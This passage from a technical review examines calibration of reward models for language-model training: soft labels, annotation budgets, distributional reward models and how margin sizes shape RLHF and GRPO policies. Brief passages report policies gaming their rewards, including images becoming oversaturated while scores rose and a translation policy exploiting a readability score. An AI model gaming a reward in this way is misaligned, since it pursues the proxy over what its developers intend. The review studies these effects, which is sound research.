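| Five levels | 81.0% | 0.571 | 85.8% | 0.570 |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 0.571 | 87.0% | 0.570 |

Finer labels made the models rank RewardBench pairs better, but the log loss, which compares each prediction with the Skywork model's probability on held-out pairs, hardly changed. So the finer labels didn't noticeably improve the models' probabilities on familiar data. This fits the earlier point that unbiased binary labels already have the right target. The simulated labels were built to satisfy the key assumption, so the experiment can't show whether people's ratings would satisfy it.

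In a second experiment, on 32,768 pairs, including tied pairs in the training data had a much larger effect on the probabilities. Without them, log loss was 1.04 for the Llama model and 6.48 for the Gemma model, both worse than the 0.69 that a constant 50% would achieve. When a quarter of the pairs were ties labelled 0.5, log loss fell to 0.33 and 0.60, while RewardBench accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points. Training only on ties made the models useless for ranking, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that including close pairs matters more for calibration than the number of levels on the scale.

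### More pairs or more votes per pair?

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, annotating a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If each vote costs that much, 50,000 votes cost between $5,000 and $35,000. A developer can use them to label 50,000 pairs once each or 5,000 pairs ten times each.

For training, statistics favour more pairs. Suppose a model can't distinguish the pairs of some kind from one another and has to learn their average agreement rate. With m votes on each randomly chosen pair, the variance of the estimate is

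[average of q(1 − q) + m × variance of q between pairs] / total number of votes

where q is a pair's agreement rate. Only the second term depends on m, and it grows with m. If half of the pairs split people 90 to 10 and the rest split them evenly, 1,000 votes on 1,000 pairs estimate the average of 70% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Ten votes on each of 100 pairs give a standard error of 2.4 points. Repeated votes describe the chosen pairs more precisely but reveal less about other pairs.

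The argument weakens if the network memorises its labels. A network that memorises a single vote predicts a probability near 0 or 100%, while one that memorises the share of ten votes will typically be within about 15 points of the agreement rate. Collecting several votes per pair is also more attractive when suitable pairs are scarce. Extra pairs can also add little if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set.

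Li and colleagues tested both ways of spending 50,000 votes when they trained language models to judge pairs. With ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, they used supervised training, in which the judge learns to write the vote share as text. With one vote on each of 50,000 pairs, they used reinforcement learning. The judge writes a probability p that B is better, and receives a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

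where y is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise. This is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote, so the expected reward is highest when p equals the agreement rate. The researchers also tried a logarithmic reward. The table gives the squared distance from the share of ten votes on 1,000 test pairs.

| Method | Training votes | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10 on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 0.114 |
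| Supervised, with written reasoning | 10 on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 1 on each of 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 1 on each of 50,000 pairs | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Temperature scaling only | Separate calibration set | 0.084 | 0.117 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on many single votes uses annotations more efficiently, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. The squared-error results support this conclusion, but Qwen did worse with the logarithmic reward than with either kind of supervised training. On Gemma, temperature scaling also beat both supervised versions, though the supervised versions agreed with the majority more often.

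The experiment changed both the training method and the distribution of votes, so it can't separate their effects. Supervised training on text is also limited because its loss ignores that "0.6" is closer to "0.7" than "0.1" is. A Bradley–Terry model would allow a cleaner test because the same loss works for single votes and vote shares. The researchers also tested against real people's judgments, using 1,000 pairs with three expert votes each, but they reduced those votes to a majority. Gemma matched the majority in 73.2% of cases after reinforcement learning with the squared-error reward, and in 72.5% after supervised training with reasoning.

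In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting several votes per item by default when judgments are subjective. Training small classifiers on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced excess log loss against the annotators' votes from 0.367 to 0.319 (13%) on ChaosNLI, from 0.596 to 0.406 (32%) on a set of ambiguous photographs, and from 0.430 to 0.361 (16%) on a politeness dataset with only 6.7 annotators per item. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these three reductions average 20%. The experiments compared two uses of the same votes, so they do not show whether an annotation budget would be better spent on single votes for several times as many items.

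Developers can also choose which pairs to send to annotators. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labelling pairs with small predicted margins worked better than other choices when training a policy over several rounds. The study used a simulated annotator and treated every pair as equally expensive to label, although people may take longer on close pairs. Choosing pairs by their predicted margin doesn't bias the votes on them, unlike discarding pairs after seeing a close vote. But a dataset of mostly small-margin pairs provides little evidence of whether predictions with large margins are calibrated.

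For a project with a fixed budget, the evidence favours using most training votes on different pairs and reserving repeated votes for a test set. Repeated votes make it possible to measure error on individual pairs.

### Soft labels from AI judges

Language models can supply many votes cheaply, such as the about 110,000 that Li and colleagues collected from Gemini's simulated personas. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* took its soft labels from another Google model, PaLM 2-L. Model predictions like these are of practical interest because repeated human annotations are often unavailable for new tasks, including preferences between chatbot answers, according to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025).

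The resulting label describes agreement among simulated voters, or how strongly one model favours a response. More simulated votes make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the human vote share. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and a judge's simulated voters choose A 90% of the time. With enough votes, the AI label approaches 90%, and its squared error approaches 0.04. A single human vote is a worse label for one pair, with an expected squared error of 0.21. But over 1,000 similar pairs, the errors in single human votes largely cancel, while a reward model trained on the AI labels learns to predict 90%.

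Fitting a temperature to human votes could correct a judge that is consistently too confident, but it would not help if the judge's votes split on different pairs from people's. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how the spread of language models' judgments correlates with the spread of human judgments. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the correlation was weak in most settings and absent when Llama-3.1-8B ranked pairs. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, it was weak for ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Ni and colleagues found language models generally struggle to model human disagreement.

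In the table of Brier scores, training on the vote shares of PersonalLLM's ten reward models gave a score of 0.262 on human votes, compared with 0.310 for training on their majority vote. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. The artificial votes may not be the cause, since the models trained on HelpSteer3's human votes also scored worse than 0.25.

Human vote shares, too, need a description of who voted. MultiPref's vote shares, for example, combine votes from crowdworkers and experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as holding a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* evaluates AI judges against each group separately. A developer who plans to use a judge's soft labels could likewise evaluate the judge against the people whose preferences the reward model should predict.

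## Can a reward model tell near-equal responses from divided opinion?

People can split evenly over a pair of responses for two different reasons. If two answers differ only by a comma, people have little reason to prefer either and choose almost at random. If two jokes mock opposing political parties, half the public may strongly prefer one and half the other. A calibrated Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a margin of zero and a win probability of 50%. Both probabilities are correct, but a developer can't tell from them that either joke will annoy half the audience.

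To distinguish near-equal responses from divided opinion, a reward model has to predict both which response people prefer and how strongly. Several designs replace the single score with a distribution of scores to do this. The best, trained on labels that record ties, ratings or strength of preference, identify divided pairs somewhat better than chance.

### A mean and a spread for each response

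A Gaussian reward model predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats a randomly drawn person's reward for the response as a draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. If the rewards for A and B are independent, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. When the means are equal, the result is 50% whatever the spreads. The model can therefore give the two almost identical answers a σ of 0.1 and the two jokes a σ of 3 without changing either forecast.

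For the same reason, votes on an evenly split pair carry no information about the spread of either response, which affects only comparisons with better or worse responses. Suppose C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and A has a mean of 2. If A's standard deviation is 1, 92% of people prefer A to C, but if it is 3, only 74% do. A response with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 would also beat C 74% of the time. Distinguishing that response from the more divisive A requires comparisons with several opponents of different quality, but most preference datasets compare each response only once.

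Even unlimited comparisons leave the overall scale unknown. If we multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number c, it cancels:

(cμ_A − cμ_B) / √(c²σ_A² + c²σ_B²) = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give A a 76% chance, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Such a model is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameters fit any dataset equally well. Since people compare only responses to the same prompt, the scale factor c could even differ from prompt to prompt. A network that scores every prompt with the same weights will favour some scales over others, but the votes do not determine which.

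### Fixing the scale with two anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale with ratings of individual responses. Each rating records whether the reward reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response reaches each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

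σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that 16% of people call bad, 68% normal and 16% good has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings are 40% bad, 20% normal and 40% good, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

Training adds a loss on these ratings to the soft-label loss on the votes. This requires a second dataset, and the paper's error bound depends mainly on the smaller of the two, so extra preference pairs cannot make up for a shortage of ratings. In the experiments, training on half of the ratings gave nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as training on all of them.

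The researchers scored each response with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model instead of asking people for ratings, then placed the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. This takes less work, but it changes what σ means. The proof assumes that ratings vary as people's opinions do, whereas an automatic score gives each response one fixed rating, even if people would split 40/20/40. A network that predicted those fixed ratings perfectly would need very small standard deviations, and only the divided votes favor larger ones. The fitted σ therefore reflects both disagreement among annotators and the difficulty of predicting another model's score.

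The table gives Brier scores for models with 3 billion parameters. The anchors in the last row come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | MultiPref: human votes | MultiPref: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: human votes | HelpSteer3: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.267 | 0.169 |
| Gaussian | 0.242 | 0.201 | 0.264 | 0.168 |
| Gaussian with two anchors | 0.239 | 0.167 | 0.246 | 0.141 |

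The Gaussian model does about as well as Bradley–Terry without anchors, and adding anchors helps it most at picking designated answers. Among the MultiPref models, the anchored version scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, but its accuracy on human votes was slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. We would expect this if the anchors mainly passed on the DeepSeek model's preferences. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same ratings would have been a useful comparison.

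The anchors weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations (σ), and the method recovered both in a simulation where the true values were known. But the main experiments do not test whether people disagree more about responses with a large σ.

### Hidden context

People comparing the same pair of responses can choose differently because of factors missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call these factors hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They include who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and random errors of judgment.

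Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers reward by one unit for each of 80 richer users and raises it by ten for each of 20 poorer users. It raises average reward by 1.2 units per user, but users vote 80 to 20 against it. A reward model that predicts an 80% preference for omitting the information is perfectly calibrated, and a policy trained on it will learn to leave the grant out.

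Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of every pair, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives, so it doesn't depend on how strongly people prefer one response to another. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from the winners of comparisons alone.

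Distributional preference learning fits the Gaussian formula to the winners of ordinary comparisons. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced rewards. In an artificial test, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the reward equalled the number. Above 0.8, a hidden coin toss set it to either twice the number or zero. The method correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

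For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a constant c multiplies the numerator and denominator of r² by c², so r² does not depend on the unknown overall scale. A lower r² indicates more hidden context. The researchers tested r² on Anthropic's data, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one.

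| Training data | r², Gaussian version | r², fixed set of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two objectives, although the models had no labels showing which task each pair came from. The values depend heavily on the version. On the helpfulness data, the estimated share of variation due to hidden context is 11% with one version and 37% with the other. The measure can rank datasets scored by the same kind of model, but it is a poor estimate of how much people disagree.

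The researchers stress that the spread would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because it does not represent a shortage of data. It includes inconsistency within each person, so a wide distribution can mean either firm opposing views or indecision.

### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Annotators give more information when they can call a tie, or mark a preference as slight or significant, than when they can only choose one of two responses. Zhang and colleagues built a Gaussian model of these answers. It predicts a tie when a person's rewards for the two responses differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference when they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. Training matches the predicted probability of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it.

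Here is what the model would predict for two pairs with equal means but different spreads in the reward difference.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% | 31% |

People split evenly on both pairs, but their answers now distinguish near-equal responses from divided opinion. The fixed thresholds also determine the scale, because the model would predict far fewer ties if all the means and standard deviations were multiplied by ten.

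What matters for a pair is the spread of the difference, which can be small even when both responses are divisive. Take two almost identical jokes about the same party. Each may have a σ of 3, but people who like one like the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

This is 4.2 if the rewards are independent and 0.4 if ρ is 0.99. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. A new pair has no votes, so at test time they drop ρ and rank pairs by

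|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where they tune λ on separate pairs and lower values suggest division. The two similar jokes would look divisive by this measure, even though hardly anyone minds which one the chatbot tells.

More pairwise votes would not reveal the correlation. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise vote shares. It also proves that asking people for their favourite of three responses is enough to determine the means and correlations, apart from an arbitrary scale and zero point.

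The jokes show why. If a third joke mocks the other party and the public splits evenly on every pair, about half of people will pick the third joke as their favourite, and the two similar jokes will get about 25% each. If the three jokes were equally unlike one another, each would get 33%. The theorem applies to a fixed list of responses, so a reward model would still have to predict the correlations for responses that were not in its training data.

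Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings for each response. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 if the predicted ratings are split evenly between 1 and 5, and zero if they are all 3.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
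|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Gaussian, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On both datasets, the best distributional model improves the AUROC for the most divided pairs by about 0.16 over the better Bradley–Terry model, with similar accuracy. The model in the third row is trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, which ignores ties and preference strength. It detects division slightly better than chance, but its accuracy is poor. Using ties and strength ratings restores accuracy on both datasets and improves detection on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the gain in detection is too small to distinguish from chance.

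An AUROC of 0.648 is still weak. If 15% of pairs are divided, and the detection scores for divided and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, flagging the 15% of pairs rated most likely to be divided would find about 27% of the divided ones, compared with 15% by random selection.

The classifier also picked out plausibly divisive prompts in a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive five leading models' answers were. They read the top 50 and found that models differed over whether to comply or refuse in 21, and that the request was ambiguous in 8. Without a matching sample of lower-ranked prompts, we don't know how much better this is than picking at random.

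### Ensembles that vote

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree with one another, instead of giving each response a spread. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, the reward functions have weights that sum to 1, and the predicted share of annotators who prefer A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this prediction and the agreement rate averages at most ε.

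Each reward function counts fully towards the response it scores higher, whatever the margin. Pairwise calibration requires half of the weight to favour each response in both of the opening pairs, the near-identical answers and the opposing jokes, so it does not distinguish the two pairs. Its purpose is to represent coherent points of view. A developer could train one policy on each reward function, then show users several answers or choose the policy that suits each user.

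A small ensemble is enough in theory. Suppose a share p of the population prefers A. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the share of them who prefer A has variance p(1 − p)/k. The expected squared error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one choice of k annotators must do as well as the average. Twenty-five functions can bring ε down to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, and a hundred can reduce the typical error to 5 points.

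The argument assumes that every annotator has a consistent reward function, and it gives no method for finding these functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every agreement rate is known, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Vote shares also cannot reveal the real groups of annotators, because infinitely many mixtures of opinions produce the same shares.

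A well-calibrated ensemble could still contain extreme members. Another theorem limits the weight of functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, but the limit is weak when people are very divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. The theorem can limit outliers to half of the weight only if outliers are defined as functions that disagree more than three times as often, or more than about 111% of the time, which is impossible.

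In practice, the researchers train the reward models one after another. The first learns from vote shares. For each later model, they compute the residual,

residual = vote share of A − ensemble's current prediction for A

and train the new model's σ(r(A) − r(B)) towards it with a squared-error loss, where σ is again the logistic function. They then refit all the weights. If the first model votes for A and 70% of people agree, the residual is −0.3, which pushes the second model towards B. A residual of zero pushes the new model towards whichever response comes second, so the order of the responses matters. If the order is random, the two possible targets average to 50% plus the residual.

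Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of up to eight models from Llama-3-8B for each of four datasets. Two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single all-or-nothing reward function could, and the gains tapered off at about six.

That benchmark is easy to beat on divided data. If a share p of annotators side with the majority, the best all-or-nothing function has a squared error of (1 − p)², while a constant forecast of 50% has an error of (p − 0.5)². The difference is 0.75 − p. The average majority share in MultiPref is 63%, so always predicting 50% beats the benchmark by about 0.12, and any reward function paired with its own negative makes that prediction. The constant forecast would also narrowly beat the benchmark on HelpSteer2, where the average share is 74%, but not on PersonalLLM (76%) or a set of Reddit summaries (84%). A Bradley–Terry model trained on the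 same vote shares would be a more informative comparison, since its probabilities aren't restricted to 0 and 1.

The members of each ensemble ranked responses differently. In the MultiPref ensemble, rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. But a model trained on its predecessors' errors will tend to rank responses differently from its predecessors whether those errors reflect a minority view or noise in four votes.

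### Scores from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) represents quality with the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9. If p_A(s) is the probability that response A gets score s, the win probability is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's score is below s)

The paper argues that a distribution with several peaks can represent conflicting opinions. This works for a single response, where half of the probability can be on 1 and half on 9. For a pair, however, the formula assumes that the scores are independent. If two jokes both have that distribution because the people who give one a 9 give the other a 1, nobody is indifferent, yet the formula gives each joke a 25% chance of winning and a tie the remaining 50%. If two answers are both certain to score 5, the formula gives each a win probability of zero. A developer would have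 to split the ties evenly to get a usable forecast.

The training labels don't record disagreement either. The training data consists of about 130,000 pairs from public datasets, each with one chosen response. The loss falls as probability shifts towards a score of 9 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, so training rewards confident separation. A second version adds labels of bad, normal or good, which concentrate probability on scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9.

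On RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the original Qwen2.5-32B to 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with the quality labels. The researchers computed ECE by grouping the scores into the three quality levels and comparing them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. A low value means that a response the model rates "good" with 90% confidence usually has the verified label "good". A joke that half of people love and half hate has only one verified label, so the test cannot measure whether a model predicts the split.

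Better accuracy could also explain much of the fall in ECE. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%, so the ECE of a model that was always 96% confident would have dropped from about 26% to 15% and then 5%.

### What each method needs and what its spread means

| Method | Training labels in the experiments | What a wide spread can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | One winner per pair | Disagreement, indecision or mixed instructions |
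| Two-anchor Gaussian | Vote shares, plus automatic quality ratings | Disagreement, or an automatic rating that is hard to predict |
| Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian | Several votes per pair, with ties and strength | Strong preferences in both directions |
| Zhang and colleagues' classifier | Several ratings per response | Some people rate the response very high and others very low |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair | Reward functions that rank the pair differently, by any margin |
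| Ordinal scores | One winner per pair, with optional quality labels | Low model confidence or disagreement |

A wide spread in a reward model's scores could reflect the model's ignorance or disagreement among annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the variance of its scores as a measure of the model's confidence, but also uses the distribution to represent annotator disagreement. A network can also wrongly predict strong disagreement about an unfamiliar kind of response.

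Halpern and colleagues compare their ensembles' votes with annotators' vote shares on new pairs, but a match doesn't show how strongly people feel. Zhang and colleagues' AUROC test checks whether a model can pick out pairs with strong opposing preferences, but it compares them with pairs on which people agree. A more direct test would use only pairs with vote shares near 50% and check whether the model's spread is larger when annotators have strong opposing preferences than when most of them rate the pair a tie. A calibrated Bradley–Terry model would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test, because it gives all these pairs a margin near zero. MultiPref already has suitable labels for this test.

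## How does the size of a reward margin affect the trained policy?

The size of a margin matters when the training objective includes another term, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model or a second reward. A developer can usually compensate by strengthening the penalty if every margin is too large by the same factor, but no penalty strength corrects them all if only some are too large. Other training methods use only the order of the scores, or rescale them separately for each prompt.

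### Reward minus a penalty

Standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any prompt, the best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to

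π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The odds between two responses are therefore

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Training multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends only on the margin and β. Dividing every reward by T has the same effect on this factor as multiplying β by T. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this equivalence to treat β as a correction to the reward's scale. A reward model whose margins are all twice too large gives the same policy at β = 0.2 as a calibrated one at β = 0.1. Developers who try several values of β and keep the best policy will correct uniform overconfidence without measuring it, so fitting a temperature first helps them little.

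Uneven overconfidence is different. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on one pair and 88 to 12 on another, and the reward model gives both a margin of 2.

| Agreement rate | Calibrated margin | Reported margin | Odds multiplier, calibrated, β = 1 | Odds multiplier, reported, β = 1 | Odds multiplier, reported, β = 2.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 2 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

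Raising β to 2.36 corrects the first pair and spoils the second.

A weaker penalty makes the multipliers much larger. At β = 0.1, the 70% pair's multiplier is about 4,800 with the calibrated margin and 490 million with the reported one. If the reference policy writes A and B about equally often, this difference hardly matters, because the trained policy nearly always writes A with either margin. But if the reference policy writes B a million times as often as A, the calibrated margin leaves B about 200 times as likely as A, while the reported margin makes A nearly 500 times as likely as B. Inflated margins can therefore make a policy favour text that the reference model almost never produces, where the reward model's scores are least trustworthy.

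These figures describe the best possible policy under the objective. Real training usually stops before reaching it, so the actual shifts are smaller.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With a single reward model, only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by a temperature doesn't change which response is kept. Miscalibration does harm only if the model's errors give a worse response the highest score.

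### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that shifting or rescaling a group's rewards leaves its advantages unchanged. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Dividing every reward by T therefore has no effect, instead of acting like a larger β.

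In a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the other −1, so a pair that people split 51 to 49 pushes the policy as hard as one they split 99 to 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, the method in effect divides the reward by its standard deviation on each prompt. This corrects a reward model that is overconfident by a constant factor within each prompt, even if the factor differs between prompts. But it also inflates margins that are small because people have little reason to prefer either response.

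Random errors in near-tied scores partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their reward models gave similar generated images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the small spread turned trivial differences into large advantages. As a result, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

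Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate within the group as its reward. This reduced the problem, more likely because the comparison model orders similar images better, or gives inconsistent results on near-ties, than because win rates restore the size of the margins. If four images have a consistent order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 however close the images are, and GRPO converts these to the same four advantages as before.

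*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes a similar effect on tasks where success is rare. It shows that when every attempt in a group fails, tiny differences in a supplementary reward grow to the full scale of the advantages. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports that dropping such groups or removing the division by the standard deviation can prevent the resulting collapse.

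*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and uses only the reward minus the group mean. With calibrated margins, the 51-to-49 pair then gets advantages of ±0.02 and the 99-to-1 pair gets ±2.3. The size of the margin therefore affects training again, as do errors in it.

### Adding rewards together

Many developers add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness, while B scores 0 on both, so A wins by 0.5. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and its margins should be half as large, B should win by 0.5. Overconfidence in one reward acts as extra weight on it, and changing β cannot undo this because β rescales the whole sum. The extra weight affects even best-of-n selection, because the relative scales determine the order of the totals.

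GRPO's division doesn't help either, because it rescales the total reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little within a group and to optimise those that vary a lot. In one translation task, the policy exploited a readability score and neglected consistency with the source text. *MO-GRPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives them equal influence. But a reward may vary little because the responses are equally good in that respect, and separate normalisation still gives it as much influence as a reward on which they differ greatly.

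Calibrating rewards doesn't determine how to combine them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two responses are each compared with a reference on helpfulness and harmlessness. The first has a 90% chance of being preferred on each criterion, while the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their summed Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so training treats them as equally good, although the second will often lose to the reference on one criterion.

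### Rewards based on win probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose a transformation that favours the balanced response. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a policy that samples y in proportion to π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β). Comparing this with the solution of the penalised objective shows that the reward should be log P(y is good), which under Bradley–Terry is

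log σ(r(y) − r(reference response))

If the judgments on different qualities are independent, the sum of these transformed rewards is the log of the probability that a response is good in every respect. In the example, that probability is 81% for the balanced response and about 45% for the other, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by 1.8.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the win probability as the reward, rather than its logarithm. The table shows how much each reward increases as a response's chance of beating the reference response rises.

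| Change in win probability | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With raw scores, the last improvement, which few people would notice, adds over five times as much reward as the middle one. With either the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid, it adds almost no reward. For poor responses, the log-sigmoid still rewards improvement strongly, while the sigmoid rewards it only a little.

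Both depend on accurate win probabilities, which a temperature can correct but β can't. Suppose all the margins are twice too large. At β = 1, the log-sigmoid should multiply the policy's odds of producing a response by 1.19 when the response's true chance of beating the reference rises from 80% to 95%, but the inflated margins reduce this multiplier to 1.06. For a rise from 10% to 20%, they increase it from 2 to 4.8. Overconfidence therefore weakens the incentive to improve responses that usually beat the reference and strengthens it for those that usually lose. A temperature of 2 would correct both errors, but no change in β would. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the transformed reward should level off, which is largely a question about the right temperature.

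### What the transformations achieved

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt.

They repeated training with many penalty strengths (β) and compared policies at equal divergence from the starting model, because a transformation that only shrank the rewards would look like an improvement at any fixed β that was too small. Policies trained on the transformed rewards were better at every level of divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. These policies also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional.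 The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so the two may share some biases.

Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, because it leaves every margin unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference score, where σ(r) isn't the probability of any particular event, did worse than using raw rewards.

Fu and colleagues compared several rewards for training Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback's AI-generated labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass over the training prompts, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for response length.

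| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
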